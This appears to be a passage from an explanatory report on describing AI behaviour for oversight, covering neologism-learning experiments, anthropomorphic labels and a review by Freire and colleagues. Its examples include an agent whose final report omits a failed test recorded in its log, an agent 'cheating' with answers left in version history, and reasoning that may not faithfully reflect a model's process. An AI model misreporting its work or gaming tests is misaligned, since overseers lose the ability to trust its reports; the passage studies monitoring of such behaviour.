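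All seven behaviours in the table already had ordinary names, so the results don't show that a model can put an unnamed behaviour into words. Another experiment in the neologism-learning paper came closer to testing this. The researchers trained a word on replies to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference reply, a quality that people can define but would struggle to see by reading. Gemma produced such replies 66.7% of the time with the new word, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead. However, this experiment measured how well the word controlled Gemma's replies, and an overseer would have learned more from a description of what those replies had in common.

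### Human words that suggest motives

Descriptions in ordinary words can also go beyond the evidence. Suppose an agent's log records a failed test that its final report doesn't mention. Anyone with both documents can check that the report omits a failure recorded in the log. Saying that the agent "hid" the failure also implies that it knew about the failure and wanted nobody to find out.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review research on the tendency to attribute human qualities to AI systems. They discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which people predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is more practical than working through its code, and implies nothing about whether the program really wants anything. Freire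 and colleagues find no strong evidence that current AI systems have intentions in the fuller sense, and they argue that the usefulness of such descriptions cannot provide that evidence.

The same problem affects technical terms. In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, but a model that invents a citation need not be perceiving anything. Researchers have proposed "confabulation", "mirage" and "bullshit" as replacements, but these are metaphors too. Some prefer "intermediate computations" to "reasoning" for the steps a model writes before its answer. The choice matters for monitoring, because those steps may not faithfully describe how the model reached the answer.

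If a deceptive run and an honest mistake produce the same record, a judge that sees only the record can't tell them apart, even with a label that depends on motive.

Such labels can also draw attention away from people. "The agent decided to cheat" doesn't mention the person who left the answers in the version history. Freire and colleagues warn that phrases like "the AI decided" obscure human choices about design and deployment, and so weaken oversight. Their review is mainly conceptual, and the experimental evidence they cite is more mixed than their warning suggests. In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to accept its advice, but people who attributed more feelings to it were slightly less likely to. The study didn't establish that the attributions caused either difference.

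Banning human terms would also have a drawback, because a neutral phrase such as "reaches the goal by an unintended route" would probably convey less to a strong monitor than the word "cheating" does. Freire and colleagues accept mentalistic words as shorthand if users make the scope of those words explicit.

An overseer can therefore use the human word when instructing a judge but ask for observable facts in the verdict. For the agent with the failed test, the judge would write that the log records a failure that the report omits. The company can investigate the motive separately, for example by checking whether the agent omits more failures when told that nobody will read the log.
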